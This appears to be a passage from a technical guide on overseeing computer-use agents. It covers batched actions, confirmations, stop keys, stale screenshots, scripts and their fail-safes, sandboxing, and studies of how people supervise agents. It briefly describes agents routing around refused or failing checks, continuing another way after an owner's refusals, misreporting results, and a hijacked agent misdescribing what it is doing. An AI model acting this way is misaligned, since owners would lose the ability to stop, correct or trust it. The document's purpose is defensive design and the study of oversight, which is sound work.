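The harness can check every action without asking the owner about each one. Six prompts for one email would be tiresome, and five of them would concern steps she can easily undo. OpenAI's rule for batches is to stop before the first action that needs confirmation. For the invoice, the harness would run actions 1 to 5 without asking, then show the owner the finished draft, with the full address in the recipient field, and ask her to approve it before running action 6.

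On a web form, the first action that needs confirmation may come well before the click on "Submit", because OpenAI treats typing sensitive data as sending it. The harness would then stop at the first phone number, even if the same batch ends with that click.

The sample programs differ in how much of this they provide. Anthropic's runs every block in the response in order and checks only for errors, so the developer has to add the confirmation. OpenAI's software kit accepts a `before_action` function, which the sample uses to check whether an action is allowed. Another OpenAI sample, which types a note into a text editor, brings the editor into focus before every action and rejects any input except that note, "Select All" and "Save". The rule can be this strict because the whole task is set in advance, and an agent that answers email would need a broader one.

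If the owner declines action 6, Anthropic's interface still requires a result for it, and the harness should state in that result that she refused. If it reported only an error, Claude might treat the refusal as a technical fault and try to send the email with a keyboard shortcut. Similarly, if she presses a stop key halfway through and later resumes the task, the harness has to explain the stop in the result of the interrupted action, because Anthropic's fixed sentence for skipped actions mentions only an earlier failure.

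A simpler option for developers who can't build these checks is the `disable_parallel_tool_use` setting, which limits Claude to one action per turn. The harness then receives each click separately, and the model can see the updated screen before choosing its next action, so it can locate the Send button, for example, before clicking it.

Sending the email takes much longer, though. A screenshot counts as an action too, so if Claude requests one after each of the six steps, the task takes twelve turns, more than the ten that Anthropic's sample loop allows. The harness can cut this to six by attaching a screenshot to each result. The setting only creates the checkpoints, so a harness that doesn't ask the user anything at them will still send the email to the wrong Miller.

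### How much fits into one action

Even when a model returns only one action per turn, that action can include many keystrokes. Action 5 in the example types a whole message. Anthropic's `type` action accepts a string of text, and OpenAI's desktop sample types such a string with no delay between keystrokes, so nobody can stop it in the middle of a word.

Typing line breaks in a mail program is usually harmless, because the text stays in the draft until somebody sends it. But some chat programs send a message whenever the user presses Return. If the harness types text with three line breaks into one of these programs, it may send three messages before the next checkpoint.

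Anthropic's `key` action can press a key up to 100 times. This is convenient for tabbing through a long form, but pressing Delete 100 times in a list of emails could remove 100 messages, and a harness that counts actions would record only one action. Another action holds a key down for up to 300 seconds, and a held key repeats in many programs.

A harness can divide these actions. It receives the key and the number of repetitions before anything happens, so it can require approval for repeated Delete presses or check for a stop request between presses. Anthropic tells developers that their code must honour the count, but doesn't require them to deliver all 100 presses without interruption.

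The `wait` action can also last up to 300 seconds. If the harness sleeps through the wait, it has to record any stop request made during that time and check for it before running the next click. Otherwise an owner may press the stop key, see nothing move, and leave, believing that the agent has stopped.

### A stop that comes too late

Stopping the agent by hand takes time, because the owner has to notice the mistake, understand it and press the key. Whether the owner can do this fast enough depends on how the harness spaces the actions and when it checks for a stop request.

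Let *n* be the number of actions in the batch and *j* the action at which the error becomes visible. The harness runs one action every *d* seconds, and the owner needs *r* seconds to react. If the harness tests for a stop before each action, the number of further actions that run is about

min(*n* − *j*, *r*/*d*)

The first term is the number of actions left. The second is how many the harness starts while the owner is reacting, rounded down. If the harness tests for a stop only between calls to the model, it runs all the remaining actions, so the number is simply

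*n* − *j*

In the email example, *n* is 6, and *j* is 3 because the wrong Miller's address appears when the harness presses Return. The following figures are illustrative and assume the owner is watching and reacts in one second. The second case is a longer batch in which the first action goes wrong, for instance by opening the wrong folder.

| Batch | Interval *d* | Further actions if the harness tests before each | Further actions if it tests only between calls |
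| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Email, 6 actions, error visible at action 3 | 0.1 s | 3, including Send | 3, including Send |
| Email, 6 actions, error visible at action 3 | 3 s | 0 | 3, including Send |
| 20 actions, error visible at action 1 | 0.1 s | 10 | 19 |
| 20 actions, error visible at action 1 | 3 s | 0 | 19 |

When actions are 0.1 seconds apart, the stop key can't prevent the email from being sent under either design. Send comes three intervals after the wrong address, so the owner would have to press the key within 0.3 seconds. In general, she can prevent the last action only if *r* < (*n* − *j*) × *d*, where *r* is her reaction time, *n* is the number of actions, *j* is the position of the mistake and *d* is the interval between actions. The 0.1-second interval is realistic because it is the default delay in the open-source tool that accepts 20 actions.

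At 3 seconds per action, whether the email is sent depends on when the harness checks for a stop. Suppose the owner presses the stop key after one second. If the harness checks before each action, it stops before clicking in the message area. If it checks only between calls, the agent sends the email eight seconds after she presses the key. That would be an especially bad design, because the harness had plenty of time to stop.

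A developer could slow a batch down. With three seconds between actions, the email takes about 22 seconds at Xu's average delay, much less than the 39 seconds for six separate responses. But this helps only while somebody is watching. If the owner is writing a report in another window, *r* might be ten minutes, which is too long for any reasonable interval to offset.

The formula also treats each action as something that can't be stopped partway. If an agent is deleting 100 emails with a single action that repeats a key press, and the owner notices the mistake and tries to stop it after the third deletion, the other 97 emails will still be deleted unless the harness checks for a stop between key presses.

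A blocking confirmation doesn't have this weakness. When the harness reaches action 6, it asks whether to send the invoice to this address and runs nothing until the owner answers. She has as long as she needs to read the question, whether the first five actions took half a second or 15 seconds. She may still approve the wrong address without looking at it.

A confirmation covers steps that the developer recognised in advance as consequential. The stop key is for other mistakes, such as when an agent opens the wrong client's folder and starts renaming the files in it. In a fast batch, the stop key can limit such damage but rarely prevent it.

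### When another application comes to the front

In foreground control, a colleague's chat message may open a window and take the keyboard focus just after the agent clicks "Forward". The harness may then type "Miller" into the chat and press Return, which sends the name to the colleague. It then continues with the rest of the batch.

Some open-source tools check for this. Glama's *computer_batch* describes a Mac tool that checks before every action whether the frontmost application is on a list allowed for the session. If the chat program isn't on the list, the tool stops the batch before it types anything. The 20-action tool also stops at the first error, but its description doesn't mention checking the frontmost application. Typing into the wrong window doesn't necessarily cause an error, so that tool might finish the batch in the chat.

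A list of allowed applications catches only some of these cases. If the owner has approved both the mail program and the chat program, the test passes whichever one is in front. Glama also lists a stricter tool that records which application the batch is meant for. It can report, for example, that Claude's own window is in front instead of the text editor TextEdit.

This third tool checks after each step as well as before it. The second check can't undo anything, but it lets the agent know that the step ran and that its effect may have landed in another program. The tool then stops and reports how many steps it completed. An agent that received only "action 2 failed" might type the name again, even though it is already in the chat.

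None of these checks distinguishes between two windows of the same program. If the owner's half-written email to her doctor comes to the front, the mail program is still the frontmost application, and the agent may add the note about the invoice to that email.

Another limit applies to batches generally. The tool that tests against the list allows screenshots in the middle of a batch, but every later click in the batch still uses the coordinates of the screenshot taken before the batch. If the draft opens 50 pixels further to the right than the model expected, the click on "Send" misses even though the right application is in front.

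### Clicking on an old screenshot

A screenshot is already several seconds old when the agent first acts on it, and it gets older with each action in a batch. If the first action comes 6.5 seconds after the screenshot, Xu's average, and the others follow at three-second intervals, the sixth relies on a screenshot more than 21 seconds old. Waiting for confirmation adds to the delay. If the owner takes ten minutes to approve the email, the harness clicks on a spot the model chose ten minutes earlier, and a reminder may have opened there since.

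*Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an ordinary example from the Forbes homepage. While the agent is deciding where to click to continue reading, an advertisement loads over that spot, and the click opens the advertisement. A person would normally see the change and wait.

They tested ten open-source agents on nine pages built for the purpose and five real websites. The pages changed in one of three ways while the agent was deciding:

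- Something moved or covered the target. Seven of the ten agents clicked the wrong thing. The other three identify page elements by name instead of by coordinates.
- A value changed. In one case, the instruction was to buy a ticket if it cost no more than $600, and the price rose to $700 just before the click. All ten agents failed on changes of this kind.
- Something expired, such as a one-time password. All ten failed here too.

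Clicking elements by name has a greater advantage over clicking at coordinates when actions are batched. If a named button has disappeared, the click usually fails with an error, and a harness that stops at the first failure skips the remaining actions. A click at coordinates always lands on something, so the batch continues.

Jiang and colleagues then added a check to an OpenAI sample program. While the model is choosing its next action, the browser records changes to the page's structure, text and layout. The program checks this record immediately before the action, and if anything relevant has changed, it cancels the action and alerts the user.

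Each of the 14 cases was run ten times. Without the check, the program failed in all 14, and a written instruction to watch for page changes didn't help. With the check, it didn't fail in any run. The check added less than 0.05 seconds to each round and left about 0.13 seconds between checking and clicking, compared with around ten seconds of planning.

The instruction failed because a model told that pages can change still has only the old screenshot to work from, and it cannot redirect the click after the page changes.

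Xu tested a similar defence for the whole desktop. The harness takes a second screenshot just before a click and compares it with the one the model used. It looks for differences in a 160-by-160-pixel square around the target, then in the rest of the screen, and then checks the list of open windows for new ones with titles such as "warning". Any significant difference cancels the click. Xu says that asking a second model to compare the screens would add about five seconds to every action, while this comparison takes less than a tenth of a second.

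In 180 trials with Claude Opus 4.6, Xu made a window appear after the screenshot but before the click, and the check stopped the agent every time. It raised no false alarms in 30 trials without such interference. But when Xu changed a web page in a way that left no visible trace, the check cancelled only one click in 45 trials, and did so because of an unrelated animation. A harness for browser tasks would also need a record of changes inside the page, like the one Jiang and colleagues used.

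Thirty trials without a false alarm are also weaker evidence than they seem, because a check that wrongly cancelled one harmless click in ten would still complete 30 trials without an error about 4% of the time. Xu ran these trials on a clean Ubuntu desktop where little moved. The check cancels a click if more than 0.2% of the pixels outside the square have changed, an area of about 64 by 64 pixels on a 1920 by 1080 screen. On a computer in everyday use, a chat notification or a playing video would exceed that. So would the owner's typing in another window, which background control is supposed to allow. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that their check has the same problem with advertisements that refresh automatically.

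A developer could compare only the window the agent is using, or only the area around the target. This would reduce the false alarms but miss a warning that opens elsewhere on the screen.

Both checks also rely on the screen looking as it did when the model chose the action. That works for the first action in a batch, but clicking "Forward" opens the draft and changes most of the window, so a literal comparison with the original screenshot would cancel action 2. The harness would have to take a new reference screenshot after each action, once the window has stopped changing. It could then detect a reminder that appears between actions 2 and 3, but it couldn't tell whether the draft that opened is the one the model expected.

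For a consequential step, the harness can avoid this by stopping the batch early. It runs actions 1 to 5, then returns a new screenshot and reports that action 6 has not run. The screenshot shows the draft with the actual address, so the model may detect the wrong Miller. Otherwise, it requests the click on "Send" again, using coordinates from the new screenshot. The harness prompts the owner for confirmation, compares the screen once more after she answers, and clicks. This adds one call to the model, so the email takes about 14 seconds plus the owner's time, still far less than six separate turns.

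A short gap remains between the last comparison and the click. Jiang and colleagues suggest that browsers could close it by accepting an action with a condition and performing the action only if the condition still holds. For the invoice, the condition could be that the recipient field contains the address the owner approved. Browsers have no such command yet, so the harness has to check and then click.

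## Scripts that control the mouse and keyboard

In the method that OpenAI recommends for its GPT-6 Astra model, the model writes code that clicks, types and looks at the screen while it runs. The harness therefore receives a program rather than the finished list of actions it gets with a batch. On a desktop, the code uses PyAutoGUI, a Python library that works with the real pointer and keyboard focus. In a browser, it uses Playwright, a library that can find buttons by name and doesn't need a visible browser window.

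The desktop version gives the model a single tool, `exec_py`, whose only input is a piece of Python code. The harness passes the code to an execution service, which runs it and returns text and screenshots. The model reads these and writes the next piece.

In early October 2026, OpenAI's guide began with code execution. It now begins with ready-made toolsets that let the developer's own code check each action, and covers code execution later. The new order is better for owners, but the recommendation for GPT-6 Astra has not changed.

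### A loop instead of a list

Suppose the owner asks the agent to archive the newsletters in her inbox. To do this with a batch, the model looks at a screenshot, sees three newsletters and returns three clicks. With code, it can write a loop like this one:

```
repeat:
    look for a message labelled "Newsletter"
    if there is none, stop
    click its "Archive" button
    wait half a second
```

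The script contains one click command, which it repeats for each newsletter in the inbox, so 300 newsletters result in 300 clicks. If the mail program leaves archived messages in the list, the script finds the same newsletter on every pass and never stops.

The harness can't list these clicks for approval beforehand, because each depends on what the screen shows after the previous one. A trial run that recorded the clicks without carrying them out wouldn't help, because the first newsletter would stay in the inbox and the harness would record the same click forever.

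Reading the code may not reveal its effects either. The owner takes "Newsletter" to mean advertising, but her mail program may have given that label to her accountant's monthly bulletin, which contains a tax deadline. Even though the code does what it appears to do, she no longer sees the deadline. To foresee that, she would need to know how the program had labelled every message.

Scripts that find buttons by their appearance are harder still to judge. PyAutoGUI can search the screen for a picture of a button and accept an approximate match. Its manual warns that the faster greyscale search can match the wrong thing. An owner who reads `confidence=0.9` in the code can't tell which other buttons look similar enough to match.

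Scripts also have some safety advantages over batches. A script can recheck the interface before each click, whereas a batch relies on an old screenshot. For example, a Playwright script can read the recipient field and stop if the address is wrong. While a script runs, the model receives nothing, so a malicious email that arrives can't give it new instructions until the script returns. But the model also can't detect a mistake until then. OpenAI's tool description instructs the model to check the screen after a short group of actions, but the sample harness doesn't enforce this.

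### Approval of the code

OpenAI's sample code prints each script in a terminal and waits for the user's approval before running it. Unless the user types "yes", the script doesn't run and the model receives a message that the user declined. A user who can read Python has as much time as they need to check the script, and can catch errors such as opening the wrong program or deleting messages that should be archived.

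The script on the screen may not show all the code that will run, because the execution service keeps variables and functions in memory between calls. One script might define a function called `tidy_inbox` and try it on a single message. The next might be just `tidy_inbox("all")`, and an owner who sees only that line has to remember what the function does.

OpenAI describes requiring approval before every script as "a conservative demonstration" and expects finished products to have rules for particular actions instead. A developer who removes the approval prompt because it annoys users has to add those rules separately.

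A more useful approval would show the owner the messages instead of the code. The first script could read the inbox and return a list of newsletters with their senders. The harness would show her the list, she would remove her accountant's bulletin, and a second script would archive the rest. This fits OpenAI's rule that one question may cover several well-defined actions. However, her approval doesn't stop the second script from archiving something else. To prevent that, the harness needs to check every click.

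### A check inside every input function

A developer can give the script a function such as `archive(message)`, which checks each message against the approved list before clicking. Every pass through a loop then gets the same check. The function can also look for a stop request, count clicks, or ask the owner before a particular action. This restores the checkpoints that disappeared when the model began returning whole programs. OpenAI tells developers to enforce permissions for generated code in such functions and in the environment that runs it.

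Such checks work best when the function has a narrow purpose. In one of OpenAI's examples, which uses single actions instead of a script, the model fills in a visitor badge. The check allows it to type only "Mira" in the name field and click only "Create badge". A general `click(x, y)` function would first have to identify the control at that point. For such clicks, PyAutoGUI's maintainer suggests storing the colour expected at the target and pausing if the screen shows another (Sweigart, 2025, *How PyAutoGUI is Used, According to Google Scholar*).

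These checks needn't cost much of the time that a script saves. OpenAI tells developers to compare designs on task success, speed, the number of model responses, recovery from unexpected screens and adherence to permission rules, but its guide gives no figures for code against single actions. A rough estimate for 40 newsletters can use Xu's average of 6.5 seconds per model response and PyAutoGUI's figure of one to two seconds for a search of the whole screen:

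| Method | Approximate time |
| :- | :- |
| One model response for each click | 4 minutes 20 seconds |
| One script without checks | 70 to 110 seconds |
| One script with an automatic check before each click | 2 seconds more |
| One script that returns to the model after every ten clicks | 20 seconds more |

The delay for the automatic check comes from Jiang and colleagues, who measured it in a browser. The figures come from different systems, so they show only the order of magnitude. On this estimate, a script could have every click checked, let the model look at the screen several times, and still take about half as long as single clicks.

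A check inside one input library covers only that library. A script is a general program, so it can use another library, run a typed command or contact a web service without clicking anything. Even a model that isn't malicious may bypass the check this way if `archive` returns an error and it looks for another way to finish the task.

OpenAI warns that neither restricting Python's global variables nor using the `vm` module in Node.js, a common way to run JavaScript, creates a security boundary, so the developer can't rely on either to hide everything else from the script. It would be safer to put the check in a separate program and let only that program click. On a Mac, the owner could grant the Accessibility permission to the checking program and withhold it from the one that runs the scripts. Windows and X11 have no such permission, so the scripts would need a stronger separation, such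 as a virtual machine.

For tasks with a few known outcomes, the model may not need to write code. With OpenAI's Decisions feature, it only chooses from complete actions the developer has prepared. For example, it could choose "archive" or "keep" for each message, and the application would carry out that action.

### PyAutoGUI's fail-safe

PyAutoGUI has its own check, called the fail-safe. According to its documentation, the owner stops a script by moving the mouse pointer into any of the four corners of the primary monitor. If the pointer is still there when the script next calls a PyAutoGUI function, the function raises an error. By default, the library also waits a tenth of a second after every call to give the owner time to reach a corner.

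A tenth of a second is too short to react to a single click, so she has to keep pushing the pointer towards the corner until it is there when the script makes a call. A script that moves the pointer with every click keeps pulling it away from her. She has longer if the newsletter script searches the whole screen between clicks. She has almost no time to interrupt a long text, because the library types it instantly unless the script sets an interval between keys.

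The test runs only when the script calls a PyAutoGUI function. In *what is the purpose of the pyautogui failsafe*, a question on the programming site Stack Overflow, a user moved the pointer into a corner during a two-second pause between clicks. The script stopped only when it reached the second click. If the user had moved the pointer away before then, the script would have continued. *Automate the Boring Stuff*, a book by PyAutoGUI's maintainer, adds that instructions other than PyAutoGUI calls don't get the tenth-of-a-second delay. A script deleting files through typed commands can therefore continue while the pointer is in the corner.

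A second monitor makes the gesture harder. If it is to the right of the primary monitor, pushing the mouse right moves the pointer onto the second screen, so the owner has to aim for a corner on the left.

One line of code turns off PyAutoGUI's fail-safe, and another changes the delay. PyAutoGUI's documentation strongly advises against disabling the fail-safe. OpenAI tells developers to keep it enabled and repeats this in the tool description that the model reads. But the model writes the code, and OpenAI's sample runs it without checking for the line that disables the fail-safe.

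Even when the fail-safe works, it may not end the task. Scripts that have to cope with slow pages often catch errors and try again, so they could also catch the fail-safe's error and resume clicking once the pointer leaves the corner. If the error does end the script, the execution service may return it to the model as text, and the model may write another script. The developer has to make the harness stop the task when it receives this error.

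For remote and background sessions, it matters which pointer PyAutoGUI reads. The documentation doesn't discuss these sessions, but the way the test works suggests the following:

| Where the agent works | Can the owner use the fail-safe? |
| :- | :- |
| On her own desktop through PyAutoGUI | Yes, if she is at the computer |
| On a separate desktop that she can see and control | Probably, by moving that desktop's pointer |
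| On a separate desktop without a live view | Not with her own mouse |
| In a browser through Playwright | No, because Playwright doesn't run PyAutoGUI's test |
| In the background through a driver such as Cua's | No, for the same reason |

PyAutoGUI's manual still lists tests in virtual machines and a "kill switch" keyboard shortcut as future work. Sweigart would like people to be able to pause and restart scripts, and has considered replacing the error with a window that offers to quit. He hasn't made that change because it would alter how existing scripts behave.

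He also quotes traffic-noise analysts who suggest running their scripts after working hours, since people can't use the computer while the scripts run. But then no one is there to stop a script by pushing the mouse into a corner.

### Limits on the environment

A developer can limit what a script can reach by restricting the sites, the account or the machine it uses. These limits work without anyone watching, no matter how many times the script clicks.

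OpenAI recommends allowing only listed sites and blocking all others. If the script can reach only the owner's mail provider, it can't upload her invoices to a stranger's site or leak her address through a link. But, as with app approvals, it can still email either to anyone.

A restricted account is better for signed-in work where the service offers one. If the agent's account can read and archive messages but not send or permanently delete them, the mail service blocks any attempt by the script to do either. The accountant's bulletin still disappears from the inbox, because the owner wanted the agent to archive messages, but she can get it back.

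The third option is an isolated machine. OpenAI wants generated code to run in a disposable container or virtual machine with as few permissions as possible, separate from the program that holds the developer's credentials. One of its example containers has no access to outside websites, and OpenAI tells developers not to give it their personal files, so a faulty script there can't damage those files.

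To archive her newsletters there, though, the agent needs her signed-in mail account, and the machine then protects her mailbox no better than Windows' agent workspace does. In the April 2026 version of the instructions for its *GPT-5.4 CUA Sample App*, OpenAI told developers not to use the sample with signed-in, financial, medical or other high-stakes sites. Like Anthropic's warning about screen control, this rules out most of the work an owner would want done in her own accounts.

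Isolation also affects what she can see. The example container has no live view, so she has to run a command each time she wants a picture of the screen. Another of OpenAI's examples shows the desktop in a browser tab and lets her control it. If she followed the instructions, the April sample app ran its browser without a visible window, but she could review screenshots and events in a console.

However, a separate machine gives her a strong stop control. In OpenAI's desktop example, one command removes the whole desktop and any script running on it, even if the script has turned off PyAutoGUI's fail-safe.

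### Limits on time and steps

OpenAI's sample loop allows the model 20 responses. If the 20th still contains code to run, the harness raises an error without running it, so the model gets at most 19 rounds of scripts. This limit is tight for an agent that makes one click per response, but a single script can click hundreds of times and still count as one response.

Time limits are more useful, but only if they stop the code itself. The sample waits 30 seconds for a script to finish, but OpenAI warns that this limits only how long the harness waits. The script runs on a separate service and may continue after the harness stops waiting. An owner who sees the error message could think the agent has stopped while the script is still archiving her mail. Closing the harness's terminal might not stop the script either. The execution service itself has to end the script when time runs out.

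Even when a deadline works, a script can click many times before it is stopped. With PyAutoGUI's default delay, a script can make almost 300 calls in 30 seconds, and more if it shortens the delay.

A limit on clicks fits the newsletter task better. If the owner expects about 40 newsletters, the `archive` function could be limited to 50 runs. That would end the loop that keeps finding the same message, and it would contain the damage if the mail program had labelled half the inbox as newsletters. It wouldn't protect the accountant's bulletin if that was among the first 50 messages archived.

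The limit should apply to the whole task. If it reset with each new script, a model that reached the limit could write another script and archive 50 more messages.

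## Experiments on people who supervise agents

Confirmations, stop keys and visible cursors work only if the owner notices what the agent is doing, understands it and decides in time, whereas a limit on clicks works even when nobody is watching. Researchers have begun to measure how well people supervise agents that operate a graphical interface, and also coding agents, which mostly ask about typed commands and file changes. Results for coding agents may not apply to clicks in a mail program, because the people who supervise coding agents are usually developers reading text they were trained to read.

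### Overseeing an agent on manipulative websites

Many websites use dark patterns, designs that push visitors towards choices they wouldn't otherwise make, such as a pre-ticked box that shares their data with advertisers. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, used them to compare agents, people, and people overseeing an agent. They built 16 imitation shopping, social media and video sites, each with one dark pattern.

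Six agents first worked through the sites alone. Operator did best, avoiding 11 of the 16 patterns and stopping to ask the user at the other five. The agents rarely recognised a trick, even when they avoided it. None identified more than six, and they often avoided one by choosing the first or cheapest product. Claude 3.7 Sonnet noticed a duplicate item that a shop had slipped into the basket but checked out anyway.

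Then 22 people each did eight of the tasks themselves and oversaw Operator on the other eight. The researchers didn't tell them that the study was about manipulation. The overseers watched recordings of Operator at work. They could pause a recording or skip the task, and letting it play counted as approval. These are the results for six of the sites:

| What the site did | People alone who avoided it | Overseers who avoided it | Operator alone |
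| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Added an item to the basket | 70% | 100% | Avoided it |
| Ticked a consent box in advance | 33% | 80% | Asked |
| Worded a consent box confusingly | 45% | 82% | Asked |
| Pressed for personal data | 25% | 50% | Asked |
| Disguised important information | 20% | 33% | Asked |
| Made an optional account look compulsory | 40% | 25% | Asked |

Averaged over all 16 sites, people avoided the trick 72% of the time when working alone and 85% of the time when overseeing an agent. Tang and colleagues write that oversight helped in 14 of the 16 tasks, but their results show an improvement in ten, no change in four and a decline in two. Each percentage comes from only about 11 people, so the decline on the site with the optional account could mean that four out of ten people avoided the trick alone and three out of twelve did so as overseers.

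Much of the improvement came from caution. The overseers often ended a task as soon as the agent did something unexpected, such as accepting terms and conditions without scrolling through them. This avoided the trick even when they hadn't spotted it, but left the task unfinished.

The overseers did worst on the five sites where Operator had stopped to ask. If the recordings contained the same questions, the agent asked at the right moments and people still let it continue, in at least half of the cases on three of the sites. One reason may be that the step looked normal. A confirmation prompt doesn't help much if the owner sees nothing wrong with the step, and participants working alone often accepted registration because they were used to it from other websites.

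Overseeing the agent also narrowed what people looked at. They reported noticing no manipulation in 66% of cases when overseeing it, compared with 59% when they worked alone. Several looked only at the product the agent had chosen. One said, "The AI agent clicked one for me; I did not even see other ones." Likewise, if an owner watches an agent pick one of two clients named Miller, the owner might check the spelling of the address but never look at the other client.

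The display made this harder because it showed the agent's written plan beside the live screen. Eight participants said they switched between the two and often missed actions as a result. Thirteen had to guess why the agent had made a choice.

The study has limits. The participants used invented personal details, so mistakes had no consequences for them, and they watched a recording, so they couldn't correct the agent or take over partway. Operator has also changed since the study. But the participants were at least watching, while an owner writing a report in another window would not be.

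### Reviewing a task after it has finished

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of people who come back to an agent's work later, as an owner does when their agent has just run a whole script. The studies used Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research system in which an agent browses the web while the user can edit its plan, take over the browser and approve important actions. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company who had used agents before.

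In the first study, people gave the agent several tasks at once and reviewed the results in the standard display, a long list of steps with summaries and screenshots. The person and agent together got the wrong result in one of nine attempts to order a pizza, five of ten attempts to collect recipes, and ten of twelve attempts to calculate the savings from annual aquarium passes.

In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Only three of the participants noticed, and none of them arrived at the correct answer. In the failed pizza order, the agent's log listed three items and the participant believed the log, although the basket in the browser contained two.

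The second study tested three shorter displays, which the researchers made by hand:

- a flowchart of the agent's main steps
- a written answer with links to supporting screenshots, called the citation display
- a specification, which listed the task's requirements with a tick beside each one the agent had met, followed by the assumptions it had made.

| Display | Wrong results judged correctly | Right results judged correctly | Average time |
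| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6 min 31 s |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 6 min 30 s |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 8 min 45 s |

People who accepted a wrong result often explained that the agent's approach seemed reasonable. The flowchart encouraged this because it showed a sensible sequence of steps but hid how badly the agent had carried one out. For an invoice, "find client, attach file, send" would look fine even if the agent had picked the wrong client named Miller. But each display was tested with its own three tasks, so some of the difference between displays may be due to easier tasks.

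The third study tested a display that combined the specification with the full list of steps. Clicking a requirement took the reader to the evidence for it. Twelve new participants judged four results with this display and four with the standard one, and half the results were wrong.

| | Standard display | New display |
| :- | :- | :- |
| All results judged correctly | 73% | 77% |
| Average time | 233 s | 221 s |
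| Time when people caught a wrong result | 271 s | 230 s |
| Confidence, from 1 to 7 | 4.2 | 4.6 |
| Confidence when people accepted a wrong result | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The published averages imply that people caught 13 of the 24 wrong results with either display. Accuracy rose slightly with the new display because people rejected two fewer correct results. The new display saved people about 40 seconds when they found an error, but it also made them more confident when they missed one. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that the green ticks may have contributed to this confidence, since the display repeated the agent's claim to have met a requirement even when the claim was false.

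These numbers are rough because the study had only 12 participants. Nearly all the statistical intervals include no effect, and the interval for misplaced confidence only just excludes it. The participants could also use a browser and had up to about five minutes for each result, so many did the task again themselves, which would leave an agent's owner with little reason to use it.

### When the agent does more than the owner asked

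An agent that has obeyed a malicious email proposes actions its owner never requested. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested how people respond to such actions, though without an attacker. The agent was a simulated everyday assistant that used the services' own tools instead of a mouse.

The 113 participants, none of whom worked in the software industry, supervised it through a scripted day of email, travel and shopping. It proposed 18 actions, of which seven went beyond the assigned tasks. Each prompt described the action in plain language, including any recipient, data or amount. Yan compared three arrangements:

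- With individual approval, people answered a prompt for every action.
- With automated review, a model let eight actions through and asked people about the other ten, which included all seven unrequested ones.
- With their own rules, people chose "allow", "ask" or "never" in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private information.

The table shows how often people approved an unrequested action when a prompt asked them about it:

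| Unrequested action | Individual approval | Automated review | Own rules |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Buy a $25 lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| All seven | 40% | 46% | 67% |

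People who set their own rules did worst. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision until the prompt appeared, and then they usually approved. Part of the difference arises because people who had chosen "never" didn't see the prompt, so those who answered it were more permissive. But this doesn't explain all of it, because 60% of all unrequested actions went ahead in this group, compared with about 40% under individual approval.

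People may have noticed what the agent was doing and approved it anyway. Calling the airport may have seemed helpful, and few would object to it. Reading private messages or permanently deleting a work document is harder to explain that way. Yan also found that people felt equally in control under all three arrangements, so an owner's sense of control is a poor guide to how much of the agent's behavior she is failing to catch.

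The setting was artificial, with fake accounts and a session of about 11 minutes. Yan also recruited extra participants for the group with its own rules after random assignment had ended, and the difference between that group and the automated review group was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The test was easier than a real attack in one respect, because every prompt described the action truthfully. A hijacked agent might describe forwarding a mailbox as backing it up.

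### Approval rates for coding agents

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the permission prompts in Claude Code. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier figure of 93% for the same product. Anthropic's earlier *How we built Claude Code auto mode* uses the term "approval fatigue" for when people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

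A high approval rate doesn't by itself show that users are careless, because a perfectly careful user would approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless. To find out whether users were reading the requests, experimenters had to include a harmful one among the harmless ones.

Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on code in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. In each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which the software would not have run even if the tester had approved it. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

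Anthropic gave the same commands to auto mode, a feature in which a classifier reviews the agent's actions in place of the user, and the classifier blocked 89.0% of them. The testers caught only six commands that the classifier had let through, so requiring approval from both would have raised the share blocked to 89.6%.

These figures are Anthropic's own, published to justify making auto mode the default, and the company had a commercial reason to want fewer interruptions. Paid testers may also have cared less than they would about their own files. The fall from 17% to 5% may not be due to fatigue, because Anthropic doesn't report randomizing the position of the dangerous prompt, and testers who rush reach their fiftieth prompt sooner. Even allowing for these doubts, 13.6% among more than a thousand people is too low to be a good result.

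Users also find ways to avoid permission prompts. By Anthropic's count, 62% of users have switched permission checks off at some point or told Claude Code not to ask again about typed commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. On 22 October 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its Claude apps for individual and team subscribers, so many users will see far fewer prompts.

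### What developers say about their own oversight

Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 more, 107 of whom answered the questions about permissions. Of those, 48% said they read permission requests carefully, 34% said they skim them and 21% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said that careful reading defeats the purpose, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

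The self-reported 48% is hard to reconcile with the 13.6% who caught Anthropic's planted command. The two groups were different people, but people probably overstate how diligent they are.

These practitioners do choose sensibly which requests to scrutinize. About three quarters said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 64% said they do so for unexpected requests. 59% said they would never grant an agent access to email and other personal information. Computer-use agents are often sold for work with such information, so these practitioners may be stricter than the owners who use the agents.

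One interviewee refused several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking and continued another way. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new approach respected the refusals. A coding agent's developer wants it to find a safer alternative when a command is denied, but an owner who declines to send an invoice may mean that it shouldn't be sent at all.

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them from the authors' own company. The developers did much of their oversight before the agent acted, by restricting it and working out a plan with it. They also watched it run and reviewed the result. They aimed for efficient rather than perfect oversight, for instance by treating a passed test as a guarantee that the code was correct.

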